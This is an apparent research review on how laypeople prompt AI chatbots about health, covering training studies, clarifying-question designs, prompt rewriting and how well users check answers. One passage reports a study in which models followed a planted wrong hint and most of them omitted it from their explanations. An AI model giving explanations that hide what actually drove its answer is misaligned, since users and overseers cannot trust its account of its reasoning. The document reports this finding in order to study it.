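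Half of the participants watched a popular online tutorial for 20 minutes and then practised with ChatGPT. Their scores rose by less than one percentage point. The tutorial covered standard advice, such as giving clear instructions, assigning the model a role and specifying the format. The practice may have helped little because the participants' prompts were too incomplete to produce results they could learn from. When the researchers later asked them to improve a prompt, 13 of the 15 left it alone or made superficial edits.

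The other half practised with a tutoring program that compared their requirements with an expert's list and hinted at what was missing. If someone reversed the dimensions of a game board, for example, the program might suggest checking them or show a game with the wrong board. These participants' average score rose from 22% to 41%. They left out fewer requirements (3.2, down from 5.6) but got slightly more wrong (0.7, up from 0.5).

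The comparison suggests that people need someone or something to point out what they have left out. With only general advice to "be specific", they don't know what to be specific about. But this feedback is hard to give for a medical question. The tutoring program worked from a complete list of the right requirements, and participants could look at the finished product, whereas a person with stomach pain has neither. Even with these advantages, participants averaged only 41% after training, and the best score was 63%.

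Lessons can also improve what people do after the first prompt. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a science task in which students could accept or reject suggested prompts. Untrained students who rejected a well-specified prompt ended up with answers about 4 points worse out of 20, apparently because they replaced it with a less effective one. Students who had taken a lesson in AI literacy could reword such prompts without a comparable loss. Among trained students who had accepted a vague prompt, those who asked follow-up questions got answers about 5 points better, while untrained students gained nothing from following up. However, students chose when to follow up, so the more capable ones may have done so more often.

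The largest trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested much shorter lessons in a more realistic setting. It assigned adults in 11 Chinese provinces to consult a medical chatbot either straight away or after being given access to videos. Each video lasted no more than 30 seconds and covered matters such as how to start or end a conversation. The analysis included 2,113 people, most of them from rural areas.

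The main outcome was how well people recognised their own health needs, which assessors rated from the transcripts without knowing who had received the videos. The average rating on a five-point scale was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People who received the videos also had longer conversations, so some of the improvement may come from assessors having more to judge. The two groups' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly, so asking learners whether a lesson helped would have missed the effect.

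The chatbot in this trial asked its own questions about symptoms and medical history. In earlier tests, redesigning it had brought every measure except awareness of health needs up to the team's target of 3.5, so the team added the lessons. The lessons helped, but awareness still fell short of the target.

### How long does the skill stay useful?

Most of these researchers measured the effect within minutes, but a person who learns OARS today may not need it until a screening invitation arrives next year. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* describes a trial that gave doctors from richer and poorer regions a five-minute lesson in using ChatGPT and, two weeks later, an online questionnaire about their understanding and use of it. But doctors can practise often and already know which facts matter, so their memory of such a lesson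 is a poor guide to how long patients would remember one.

The skill could also lose value as models change. Prompting courses partly teach tricks, such as telling the model to play an expert or to think step by step. Ma and colleagues argue that software can take over this part, but only users can state what they want. They tested this by running participants' prompts through a popular program that rewrites prompts. The program raised the tutorial group's gain from about 1 point to 7, still well below the 19 points that the other group gained from training. It often filled in obvious requirements, but in 51 opportunities it never added an unusual one, such as crossing out the winning cells in a game. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, a newer model that followed instructions more closely, the benefit of training increased slightly, to 23 points.

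That model is now out of date too, and the evidence from 2026 is thinner. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared bare requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with versions that added a role or rules, some context and a format for the answer. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the fuller prompts averaged 7.50 out of 8 and the bare ones 5.67. The study used only four tasks, and members of the project wrote the prompts and judged the results. Much of the improvement in planning came from the added information about budget and preferences rather than from technique.

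The evidence on developers' instructions is mixed too. In *StudentBench* (2026), students prepared for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, with AI tutors given either minimal or expanded instructions. In a pilot, students learned more from all three tutors when the instructions were minimal. With two later tutors, the expanded instructions did better, by 3.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 4.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The groups took part at different times, so something other than the instructions may explain either result. Still, if researchers can't easily tell which style works best, it makes little sense to teach patients one.

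Among professionals, the useful skill seems to have shifted from wording prompts to managing the tools' work. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 software developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 using AI coding tools. The developers put their effort into planning, writing lasting instructions for the tools, deciding what to delegate and checking the results. Seniority did not guarantee skill at this. Of those surveyed, 99.1% had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

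Supplying the facts is the part of prompting most likely to stay useful, because even a better model can't use facts that nobody has given it. In the Chinese legal study, even Claude Opus 5's answers agreed with the courts much less often when key facts were missing. Whether OARS will stay useful is harder to predict. If a current assistant already lists the options, with the likelihood of each benefit and harm, the OARS reminder adds nothing. Repeating Rebitschek and colleagues' first study with newer models could settle this, and it would need only the same 36 prompts and no participants.

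### Do lessons widen the gap?

Experience with health literacy suggests that lessons will often help better-off people more, particularly when the lessons rely heavily on people's own initiative and resources. None of these trials shows a lesson widening the gap between more and less educated people, but none tested this fairly. Rebitschek and colleagues did not report the comparison, and Ayre and colleagues had too few participants with limited health literacy to detect anything but a large difference.

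The other results are mixed. In Li's trial, the videos raised awareness by 0.76 points among people aged 40 or over and by 0.38 among younger people, although the two groups scored about the same without them. Designers of digital services tend to worry about the older group. But rural residents gained less than urban residents (0.53 against 0.73). Li and colleagues suggest that rural residents may have engaged less with the videos, though the researchers did not monitor who watched them. They also write that the videos made rural and urban levels converge, which is consistent with a smaller rural gain only if rural residents scored higher without the videos.

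In Ma's much smaller trial, people who started with lower scores gained about as much as the others, and those who felt less familiar with language models gained, if anything, slightly more. However, the 40 minutes were too short for some non-native English speakers, who might need a longer course.

All these trials also skipped the early steps, where a public course, like the folic acid leaflet, would probably lose the most people. The researchers recruited the participants, paid some of them, and gave them the lesson just before the task. Khurana and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions because participants could close the advice on their screen. Most of these highly educated participants did not use it.

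The results therefore give more support to a reminder shown when people ask a question than to a course. OARS took a few seconds to read and nobody had to remember it, so there were fewer steps at which less educated people could fall behind. Its average effect already includes people who saw it and ignored it. A school or health service that taught the same rule in a class would probably get a smaller and less equal effect.

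Whichever material they saw in Ayre's trial, people with limited health literacy were less inclined than others to ask ChatGPT even the safer questions, such as what an illness is or what a leaflet means in simpler words. Neither lesson made people more willing to ask these questions. A handout with a ready-made request for a plain explanation might help people with limited health literacy more than another list of risks would, if someone gives it to them.

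## What can the system do so that users need less skill?

A one-sentence reminder improved people's questions, but they still had to read it and act on it. An assistant can take over more of that work by asking for missing facts, improving a clumsy request or following standing instructions about what a good answer contains. It can also give the same advice however people word the question, and end with one clear next step. But an assistant that asks and interprets more also takes up people's time, collects private information and sometimes misinterprets what they meant.

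### Asking for missing facts

A system practices *context-seeking* when it asks the user for missing facts before or while it answers. Professionals have to learn to do this, and the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that software could in principle learn to take an adequate medical history.

Software may even be more thorough than a clinician. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) compared 25 pairs of interviews about possible dementia, with one interview in each pair led by an AI agent and the other by a clinician. Of 21 important symptoms, the typical one never came up in 13.0% of the agent's interviews and 30.4% of the clinicians'. However, people who type a question into a chatbot expect an answer, not the questions they would expect if they had agreed to an interview.

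The way developers train and test assistants may discourage them from asking users questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of open-ended health answers have tended to assess a single reply. A question looks worse than a full answer in such a test because its benefit appears only after the user replies.

Newer training methods therefore simulate the rest of the conversation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) defines a question's value as the improvement its answer makes possible. The assistant practises on simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions. Because it doesn't know the limit, it has reason to ask the most useful question first. The researchers then test it with real users, who write their own requests and decide when to stop. They measure both the result and the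 burden on users.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to software engineering, where AI agents often receive vague instructions. Its model learned to prefer questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could plausibly answer. It completed 36.8% of the tasks, about as many as GPT-5, but asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Asking more often did not improve the success rate and sometimes lowered it, partly because the answers added irrelevant information. The users were simulated, so they couldn't lose patience and stop answering.

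Directly telling a model to ask clarifying questions can make it perform worse, as it did in an experiment that Sayres and colleagues cite. This fits the Chinese legal study, in which asking questions that missed the decisive facts did more harm than asking none.

### Google's Wayfinding AI

The most detailed work on how ordinary people respond to such questions comes from Google. Between February and June 2025, Sayres's team interviewed 33 people in the United States who had a recent health question and watched them try different prototypes. *Towards better health conversations*, the company's blog post on the project, quotes one interviewee whose usual method was to "throw all the words in there" and see what came back (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025).

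In the first round, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two prototypes. The first answered immediately and added questions at the end, while the second asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight people preferred the second, and one of them compared it to talking to a doctor. Nearly everyone answered questions from both.

The second round went less well. Eleven people compared a prototype that both answered and asked questions with the same model without the extra training. Some of them wanted to know about treatments rather than causes. Six preferred the prototype and three preferred the ordinary model, but only one person in ten directly answered the prototype's questions. The answers were long, people skimmed them, and the questions did not always appear in the same place. One participant took the questions for "rhetorical questions to consider".

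The team then tried to make the questions harder to miss. Twelve people compared two layouts. One had a single column with the questions below the answer, and the other had the conversation and questions on the left and the answer on the right. Six people preferred two columns and four preferred the single column. All twelve wanted the answer to be visible from the start, and some had not noticed that they could click to open it.

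The resulting prototype, the Wayfinding AI, followed three rules:

- Ask up to three specific questions in each turn.
- Give the best answer possible so far in each turn, and explain that more information could improve it.
- Explain how the user's latest reply changed the answer.

Finally, the researchers compared the Wayfinding AI with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they had built it from. They recruited 130 adults who were not health professionals and had a health question of their own that was not about mental health. Each person used both assistants for at least three minutes each, in random order, then rated them. Most participants also shared their conversations.

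| | Wayfinding AI | Ordinary Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| First replies with a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| First replies with no question | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Average number of turns when asking about the cause of symptoms | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Average number of turns when asking about something else | 3.43 | 4.44 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the longer conversations about symptoms are a clear effect. People using the Wayfinding AI often replied with the facts it had asked for. People using ordinary Gemini more often asked it to expand on its answer, changed the subject or stopped.

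Participants were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI than with the other assistant on five measures: helpfulness, relevance of its questions, understanding of their goal, fit of its answers to their situation, and efficiency in giving useful information. When they compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI on all of these except efficiency. They had no clear preference on ease of use, help in achieving their goal, or which assistant they would choose next time.

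The neutral result on ease of use is some evidence that the questions didn't burden users much. But the participants had agreed to spend at least three minutes with each assistant, whereas someone at home can leave after ten seconds. The Wayfinding AI also had a two-column layout, unlike ordinary Gemini, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout.

Sayres and colleagues measured how people rated and used the assistants, not whether they reached correct decisions. People in the Oxford trial were also pleased with assistants that had not helped them choose what to do. An assistant that asks about symptoms could therefore seem attentive and still give the wrong advice.

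One conversation with an early prototype shows what can go wrong. A man asked about the normal range for platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The prototype asked three questions, including one about his medical conditions and medicines, but he answered only the one about his test result. He kept answering one question at a time and didn't mention until his fifth message that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts. When he gave a second test result, the prototype wrongly concluded that his platelets were rising despite the drug. He had to point out that they had fallen from 642,000 to 425,000. A patient who missed that error might have thought the treatment was failing.

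### Does asking make answers more accurate?

The large Google trial *SymptomAI* did measure accuracy. From June 2025 to April 2026, researchers offered a symptom chat in the Fitbit app and randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, like an ordinary chatbot. Two asked the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when a symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

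Participants could report a health professional's diagnosis, either straight away or two weeks later. The assistant counted as correct if its five suggestions included that diagnosis. Clinicians checked 517 of these cases. The versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four versions did significantly better than the one that let the user lead.

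The size of the improvement is less clear. The researchers report that asking raised accuracy by an average of 27.57%, but do not make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The user-led version was right about 59% of the time if the increase is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points. That version also did not always offer a list of possible conditions. If the researchers counted some conversations without a list as wrong, part of the gap comes from how those conversations ended rather than from missing facts.

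The results also leave out people who gave up. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only 13,917 completed a conversation. Many of the others may never have started, so the questions can't explain all of the dropout, but the researchers do not report whether more people abandoned the versions that asked more questions. Some participants also knew their diagnosis before they began, which may have helped them pick out the relevant symptoms.

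Still, this is the best evidence so far that context-seeking improves answers to people with real symptoms. When the researchers had newer Gemini models diagnose from the same conversations, accuracy improved only slightly, though the newer models might have asked better questions had they conducted the conversations themselves.

More accurate lists of conditions may not improve decisions, since about half the loss in the Oxford trial came after the model had named a correct condition.

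It is also unclear whether people with low literacy can answer such questions. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between people who rated their own medical literacy as high and those who rated it as low. But these ratings came from a separate group who had described their symptoms in a structured survey, so they are weak evidence about who can cope with a chat. In one of the conversations that clinicians rated as poor, the user opened with "Fatigue" and answered the assistant's several follow-up questions with only "Headache". The user's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition.

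Short questions that people can answer with "yes", "no" or "don't know" should be easier to answer, especially if the system asks them one at a time. Sayres and colleagues cite research showing that two-part questions are harder to answer concisely. A button for each answer would also help people who find typing or spelling difficult.

Questions also draw out private information. The man who asked about platelets began with a question anybody might ask and ended up revealing his medicine and test results. Thu and Kocaballi (2025) identify loss of privacy as a drawback of personalised answers in *From Prompting to Partnering*, a small study of ways to make ChatGPT easier to use. Neither they nor the Google researchers measured this loss. An assistant can reduce it by asking only for facts that could change its advice, explaining why it needs them and accepting "I'd rather not say". It can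 often ask for an age range instead of a date of birth.

### When is a question worth asking?

A clarifying question helps if the improvement in accuracy outweighs the loss of users who leave because of it. Suppose an assistant answers correctly 80% of the time without asking anything and 92% of the time after one good question, but the question makes 6% of users leave without a right answer. If the assistant asks it, about 86% of everyone who started gets a right answer (0.94 × 0.92), compared with 80% otherwise, so the question is worth asking.

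Now suppose that three questions raise accuracy to 96%. Only 83% of users stay through all three (0.94³), so just under 80% of the original group get a right answer (0.83 × 0.96). That is slightly fewer than if the assistant had asked nothing.

A question is worth asking if the share of users who stay, multiplied by the new accuracy, exceeds the old accuracy. The first question would be worth asking even if it drove away 13% of users. A second question would have to raise accuracy from 92% to about 98% to make up for losing another 6% of users, and few questions improve accuracy that much.

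If the assistant first gives its best answer so far, as the Wayfinding AI did, people who leave still have an 80% chance of having received a right answer.

| Questions | Accuracy for those who stay | Share who stay | Right answers if the assistant asks first | Right answers if it answers first, then asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 92% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| 3 | 96% | 83% | just under 80% | 93% |

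Asking three questions is better than asking one when an answer is already on the screen. But users may ignore the questions, as nearly everyone did in Google's second round of interviews. If only one user in ten replies to a single question, the share of right answers rises from 80% to 81%. Answering first is better than asking first only if more than about 54% of users reply, so the better approach can depend on the screen layout.

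A change can also leave one group worse off while improving the average, so a developer who looks only at the average might call it a success. Suppose the assistant asks one question before answering, and 3% of confident readers leave, compared with 15% of people who struggle with reading. The share who get a right answer rises from 80% to 89% among confident readers but falls to 78% among people who struggle with reading.

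The calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which is unreasonable in medicine. When a user reports a severe headache, the system should find out whether it came on suddenly, even if some users leave rather than answer. Starting with the warning "If this came on suddenly, call an ambulance now" is better still, because users who leave after reading it already have the most important advice.

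### Rewriting the user's prompt

An assistant can also improve a poor prompt without asking the user anything. A second model, or the same one in an extra step, rewrites the user's message as a fuller request before the assistant answers it.

*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic prompt rewriting on real chatbot conversations in which the user had shown dissatisfaction. A model rewrote the user's message from before the complaint, and a chatbot answered the new version. With GPT-4o as both rewriter and chatbot, the new answer was better than the original in about 80% of cases and worse in 19%.

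These figures probably overstate the benefit of rewriting. GPT-4o wrote the new answers, while the old answers were the ones users had originally received, possibly from a weaker model. When a small model, Llama 3 8B, both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new answers won only 36% of the time, but they won 59% when GPT-4o answered the prompts Llama had rewritten. Much of the improvement therefore depends on which model answers. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it gave extreme scores far more often than people did.

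The rewriter often had to guess what the user meant. Human checkers found that 74 of 100 sampled rewrites relied on assumptions about the user. Most of these assumptions were plausible, but plausible ones were no more likely than implausible ones to lead to a better answer. Rewriting worked somewhat better later in a conversation, when the model had more context. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation an assistant should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

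Wrong guesses do more damage when users can't see them. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning et al., 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people tried at least ten times each to reproduce a picture with an image generator. People came closer with DALL-E 3 than with the older DALL-E 2. About half of this gain came from the better model and half from people changing how they wrote their prompts. For some DALL-E 3 users, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without their knowledge, usually by adding detail, and this eliminated 58% of the gain.

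GPT-4 had never seen the target picture, so the details it added often had nothing to do with what the person wanted. Hiding its changes may also have made it harder for people to learn from their attempts. The test was harsh, since only one picture would do, and the models are now old. Rewriting is safer when many results would be acceptable, as with a birthday poem. But a medical question is more like the target picture, because the details have to match the patient's actual symptoms. A rewriter that adds "for two days" to "I have a headache" has made up part of the patient's history.

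Letting users see and correct the expanded prompt avoids some of this. In *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), a model expanded one-sentence requests under eight headings, including who, when and why. The expanded prompts produced results that met the goals of the requests about as well as prompts written with expert care under the same headings, with no statistically significant difference. In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026), 50 people judged such expansions. Sixteen found nothing to change, 25 would have adjusted one or two headings and nine would have adjusted more, so a hidden rewriter would have got something wrong for 34 of the 50.

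Even a visible rewrite can't supply a fact the user has left out. Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Asking Questions the Right Way* that a system that infers the missing fact is "hallucinating requirements". Their program interviews the user before writing the prompt. In a pilot, the share of recommended elements included in prompts rose from 42% to 91%, and people found the work less demanding. The pilot shows that the program runs, but four participants are too few to show that it helps people in general.

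### Good questions in the hidden instructions

A deployer can write good questions into the system prompt once, so that users don't have to think of them. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest doing this with the OARS rule, their reminder to ask about options, advantages, risks and how likely each is. If someone typed "Tell me about prostate screening", the system would cover all four without being asked.

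A complete answer about screening needs the same parts for everyone, so one instruction built into the system can serve every user, including those who would ignore a reminder. This is much like adding folic acid to flour, which reaches people who would not take a supplement. Nobody appears to have tested the proposal with patients, and even the researchers' best prompts did not get complete answers from the models of 2024.

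Instructions can also specify which facts an assistant should collect. In *SymptomAI*, the instructions for the interviewing versions limited the model to two questions per turn and six turns in total. They also required it not to repeat answered questions, not to ask where in the body someone felt tired or sad, and to recommend urgent care when the symptoms called for it. The versions with standard questions did about as well as those that chose their own, so a small organisation could start with a list that its staff already use. For Marta's charity, the list might be the town, the date she moved out and what the lease says about repainting.

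Rebitschek and colleagues warn that full automation could make people less aware of their decisions and less actively involved in them. One of Thu and Kocaballi's participants praised a mock-up that helped users write prompts because "it takes a lot of thinking away". That is less welcome when a man is deciding whether to have a PSA test than when someone is writing an email to colleagues, the task in that study, because the right choice about the test depends on how he feels about the possible harms.

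The objection is stronger against a system that weighs the options for people than against one that lays them out. A person who never thought to ask about harms was not deeply involved in the decision, and learning about them gives that person more information to decide with. The assistant could then ask which outcomes matter most to the person before suggesting which option might suit them, but some users will skip this extra question.

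### The same advice for different wordings

Two people with the same problem should get the same advice even if one writes fearfully and the other calmly. Developers can reduce random variation between answers with a setting that makes the software nearly always pick the most likely next token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer.

That answer may still be wrong. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on 30 descriptions of symptoms in Japanese, combined with 60 invented people who differed in age, health literacy, anxiety and other traits. Turning down the randomness made the answers more reproducible, but the model still underestimated the urgency of cases with warning signs. Less randomness also doesn't help people who word their prompts differently.

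An assistant can deal with slanted wording by first restating the question neutrally. "Is this drug dangerous?" and "Is this drug safe?" could both become "What are the benefits and harms of this drug, and how common are they?" This is a safer form of rewriting because it doesn't have to add facts about the user. In Sarkar's sample, most of the rewrites that kept the user's meaning only improved the structure or made the request more concise.

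Restating the facts may also help in long conversations. Sankar and colleagues cite research in which models were 39% less accurate when they received information over several turns than when they received it all at once. This is a problem for any assistant that asks questions. The assistant could write a short summary of the user's answers, let the user correct it, and base its advice on the corrected version. The man with the platelet count could then have spotted the reversed dates immediately. The versions of *SymptomAI* with standard questions were told to write such a summary, but the researchers did not test its effect separately.

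Consistency across wordings has a limit, because some differences in wording convey facts. "Sudden headache" and "headache" should lead to different advice, or at least to a clarifying question. Dropping "sudden" from a summary as a matter of style would make the answers more consistent but less safe.

It is also easy to overestimate how well assistants already cope with plain language. Yun and colleagues compared technical questions with plain versions, but a model had written the plain versions by simplifying the medical terms, and the median jargon score fell only from 4.52 to 3.83. Real patients' wording may differ much more from the technical questions.

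### One clear next step

The last measure is to have the assistant choose among the answers it suggests, instead of leaving that to users. People in the Oxford trial were little better than chance at picking the right conditions from the assistants' suggestions.

However, the system shouldn't name only one illness. In *SymptomAI*, the reported diagnosis was among the assistant's five suggestions in 73% of cases but was its first suggestion in only 43%.

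Choosing an action is often easier than choosing a diagnosis, because different illnesses can require the same action. Meningitis and bleeding around the brain, for example, both require going to hospital. The assistant can therefore put "Go to an emergency department now" first, give the reason in a sentence and mention the possible causes below. If the advice depends on a fact the assistant doesn't have, it can include that fact as a condition, as in "See your GP this week, but call an ambulance if you become confused."

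Some symptom checkers already work like this. Symptomate, a free website, sorts each case into one of five levels, from self-care to an ambulance. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* counted 116,890 completed sessions in about six months of 2025, so many people are willing to use such a tool.

General chatbots can give vaguer advice than a dedicated symptom checker. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's health advice service, on ten invented cases. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111 underestimated one. The chatbots were also faster and asked fewer questions, but some of their recommendations were unclear. Patients may not benefit from a correct answer if they can't tell what to do next.

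The evidence that a clear ending improves decisions is indirect. In the German trial, people chose better after reading a result from the symptom app Ada but not after reading an answer from ChatGPT. The two differed in content as well as format, so the clearer format may not explain the better choices. A fair test would give people the same advice from the same model, once as a list of possibilities and once with a single action at the top.

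A clear recommendation is also more dangerous than a vague one when it is wrong. Someone who reads "You can stay at home" may be less likely to call a doctor to be safe than someone who reads a vague list. ChatGPT Health's advice in emergencies was often not urgent enough, and stating it more firmly would make it more dangerous. Developers should therefore measure how often an assistant misses emergencies before they make it sound more decisive.

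Not every question has one best answer. If two treatments work equally well but have different side effects, or if a screening test has a small benefit and a real chance of harm, a single recommendation can keep patients from seeing that the choice is theirs. In those cases the clear next step might be a one-page comparison of two options or a specific question to ask the doctor.

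## Can non-experts check the answers they get?

A clear recommendation is easy to follow whether it is right or wrong, so assistants often come with a warning to check important information. But people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are often the least able to check the one they get.

### What there is to check

Suppose a man with a sore knee asks an assistant which painkiller to take. He doesn't mention that he takes ramipril, a common blood pressure drug. The assistant suggests ibuprofen, gives the usual adult dose and links to a page on the NHS website.

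He can check the *source* by opening the link and finding the dose, which takes some reading but no medical knowledge. He can look for an *inconsistency*, such as two different doses in the same answer. He can also judge whether the advice is *plausible*, and it seems fine to him because he has taken ibuprofen before. The answer passes all three checks.

He will find it much harder to notice what the assistant has left out. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with ramipril, can damage the kidneys. Nothing in the answer shows that a warning is missing, so he would look for one only if he already knew about the problem.

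The link might still protect him, because a good page on ibuprofen explains who should talk to a pharmacist first. But he would have to read the whole page, not just confirm the dose. An answer can also cite sound sources but address a slightly different question, as Wen and colleagues found with research reports.

Non-experts are the best checkers of claims about themselves. The man in Google's study who corrected the prototype about his platelets could do so because he had the test results in front of him. When an assistant states its assumptions about users, they can check claims they otherwise wouldn't see. If the assistant had written "I'm assuming you take no other medicines", the man with the sore knee could have corrected it immediately.

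An assistant's explanation of its answer is less useful for checking that answer than it looks. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, then repeated them with a hint that a wrong option was correct. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. A patient's hunch is a weaker hint than the ones in the study, so the effect in real chats is probably smaller. Still, someone who tells an assistant what they suspect may get a well-argued case for it and not realize that their suspicion led to the argument.

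### What people do with the answers

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey published in 2025, covered 297 people from several countries, 63 of whom had asked a chatbot about health in the previous year. Of those 63, 12 said they had cross-checked the information and 30 said they had followed it, so at least 18 followed it without cross-checking.

These numbers are small, so the true share who cross-check chatbot answers could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%. The participants were also online crowd workers, who are not typical of the public. But the same people behaved quite differently with search engines. Of the 291 who had used one for health, 144 cross-checked what they found and 184 followed it. A search engine shows several pages at once, which makes them easier to compare, while a chatbot gives a single answer. People also asked chatbots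 about medicines less often than they asked search engines, so some may have had less reason to check.

People who described how they checked a chatbot's answer mentioned web searches, medical websites, publications and a podcast, but none mentioned asking a health professional. Asking a professional accounted for 40 of the 132 methods that people listed for checking search results. Across all sources, people who were more enthusiastic about AI cross-checked slightly less, and years of education made no difference.

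People who worry about accuracy don't reliably ask a professional either. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 71 of 115 patients and relatives were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of medical information from AI. Yet 90 of the 115 had not discussed such information with a health professional, though some may have had little to discuss.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans largely don't want medical AI to operate without human oversight. Someone who asks a chatbot at home has no such oversight unless they arrange it, which can be difficult. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) found that about a third of US adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year, some partly because they had trouble affording or getting care. Advice to check with a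 doctor is not much help to people who have that trouble.

Cross-checking can also leave people with two answers and no way to choose between them. For *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026), Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025. Half said it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate, and 54% had difficulty knowing what to trust when sources conflicted. Judging accuracy was difficult for 56% of people with lower incomes and 44% of those with higher incomes. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how well people judge accuracy, and some of those who find it easy may be overconfident.

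### Can laypeople tell good medical advice from bad?

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot answers about five common health complaints. On average, 75% of participants considered an accurate answer accurate, and 23% thought the same of an inaccurate one. Participants who rated their own health literacy higher did not trust the answers significantly more or less than others did.

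Judging this well would still not make people good at catching errors from an assistant that is usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct and a person judges them as well as the average participant did. They would accept about 68 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones. Of the 30 answers they doubted or were unsure about, 22 would be correct. Ignoring all 30 would avoid most of the errors but also throw away a lot of good advice.

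The wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision was thought accurate by 36% of participants, compared with 27% for chest pain and 11% for heartburn. People may plausibly judge familiar problems better than rare and dangerous ones, but each complaint had only one wrong answer, so the difference may come from how obvious each error was.

The errors were also artificial, written by an AI tool on request. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, without having a clinician check them. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot, since they occur when the model is meant to answer correctly.

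An older study used real mistakes and got a much less encouraging result. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted online, and four doctors rated the answers for accuracy. Laypeople called the high-accuracy answers valid 95% of the time, the low-accuracy ones 87% of the time, and answers from human doctors only 81% of the time. They were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of answer.

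However, "low accuracy" included answers that most of the doctors had marked as "maybe" accurate, and the doctors knew that an AI had written them. Six other doctors, who didn't know which answers the AI had written, rated its answers about as accurate as the human ones. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label implied, which would mean the laypeople were less gullible than the paper's title suggests.

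The most direct comparison comes from a second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, published in March 2026. They had each of their three models answer the same 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five doctors and ten laypeople then rated the 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
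| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw the largest difference in completeness, where the models were 1.21 points apart. Lay trust differed by only 0.15 points. Within each model's 30 answers, too, laypeople's trust had no significant relationship with how complete the doctors thought an answer was. This is what we would expect if omissions are the hardest fault for a non-expert to notice. (The researchers asked for short answers and capped the length of Claude's, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models.)

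The results for accuracy are more mixed. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when they were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47, but for ChatGPT and Claude the correlation was close to zero. Neither panel's members agreed very well with one another. With ratings that noisy, the correlation would have been only about 0.5 even if doctors and laypeople were judging exactly the same quality, so Gemini's result is about as high as it could be. Thirty answers per model are too few to tell why the models differed. The ten laypeople were also well educated and about 25 years old on average, so other people might do worse.

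### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 34% used chatbots for health. Among these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful.

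An answer can be helpful without being accurate, because people also value speed, low cost and plain language. Users seem to make this distinction. Healthcare Dive reports that in the October 2025 survey, only 18% of users rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient. The two surveys took place eight months apart and asked different people, so the gap between 47% and 18% is only a rough guide.

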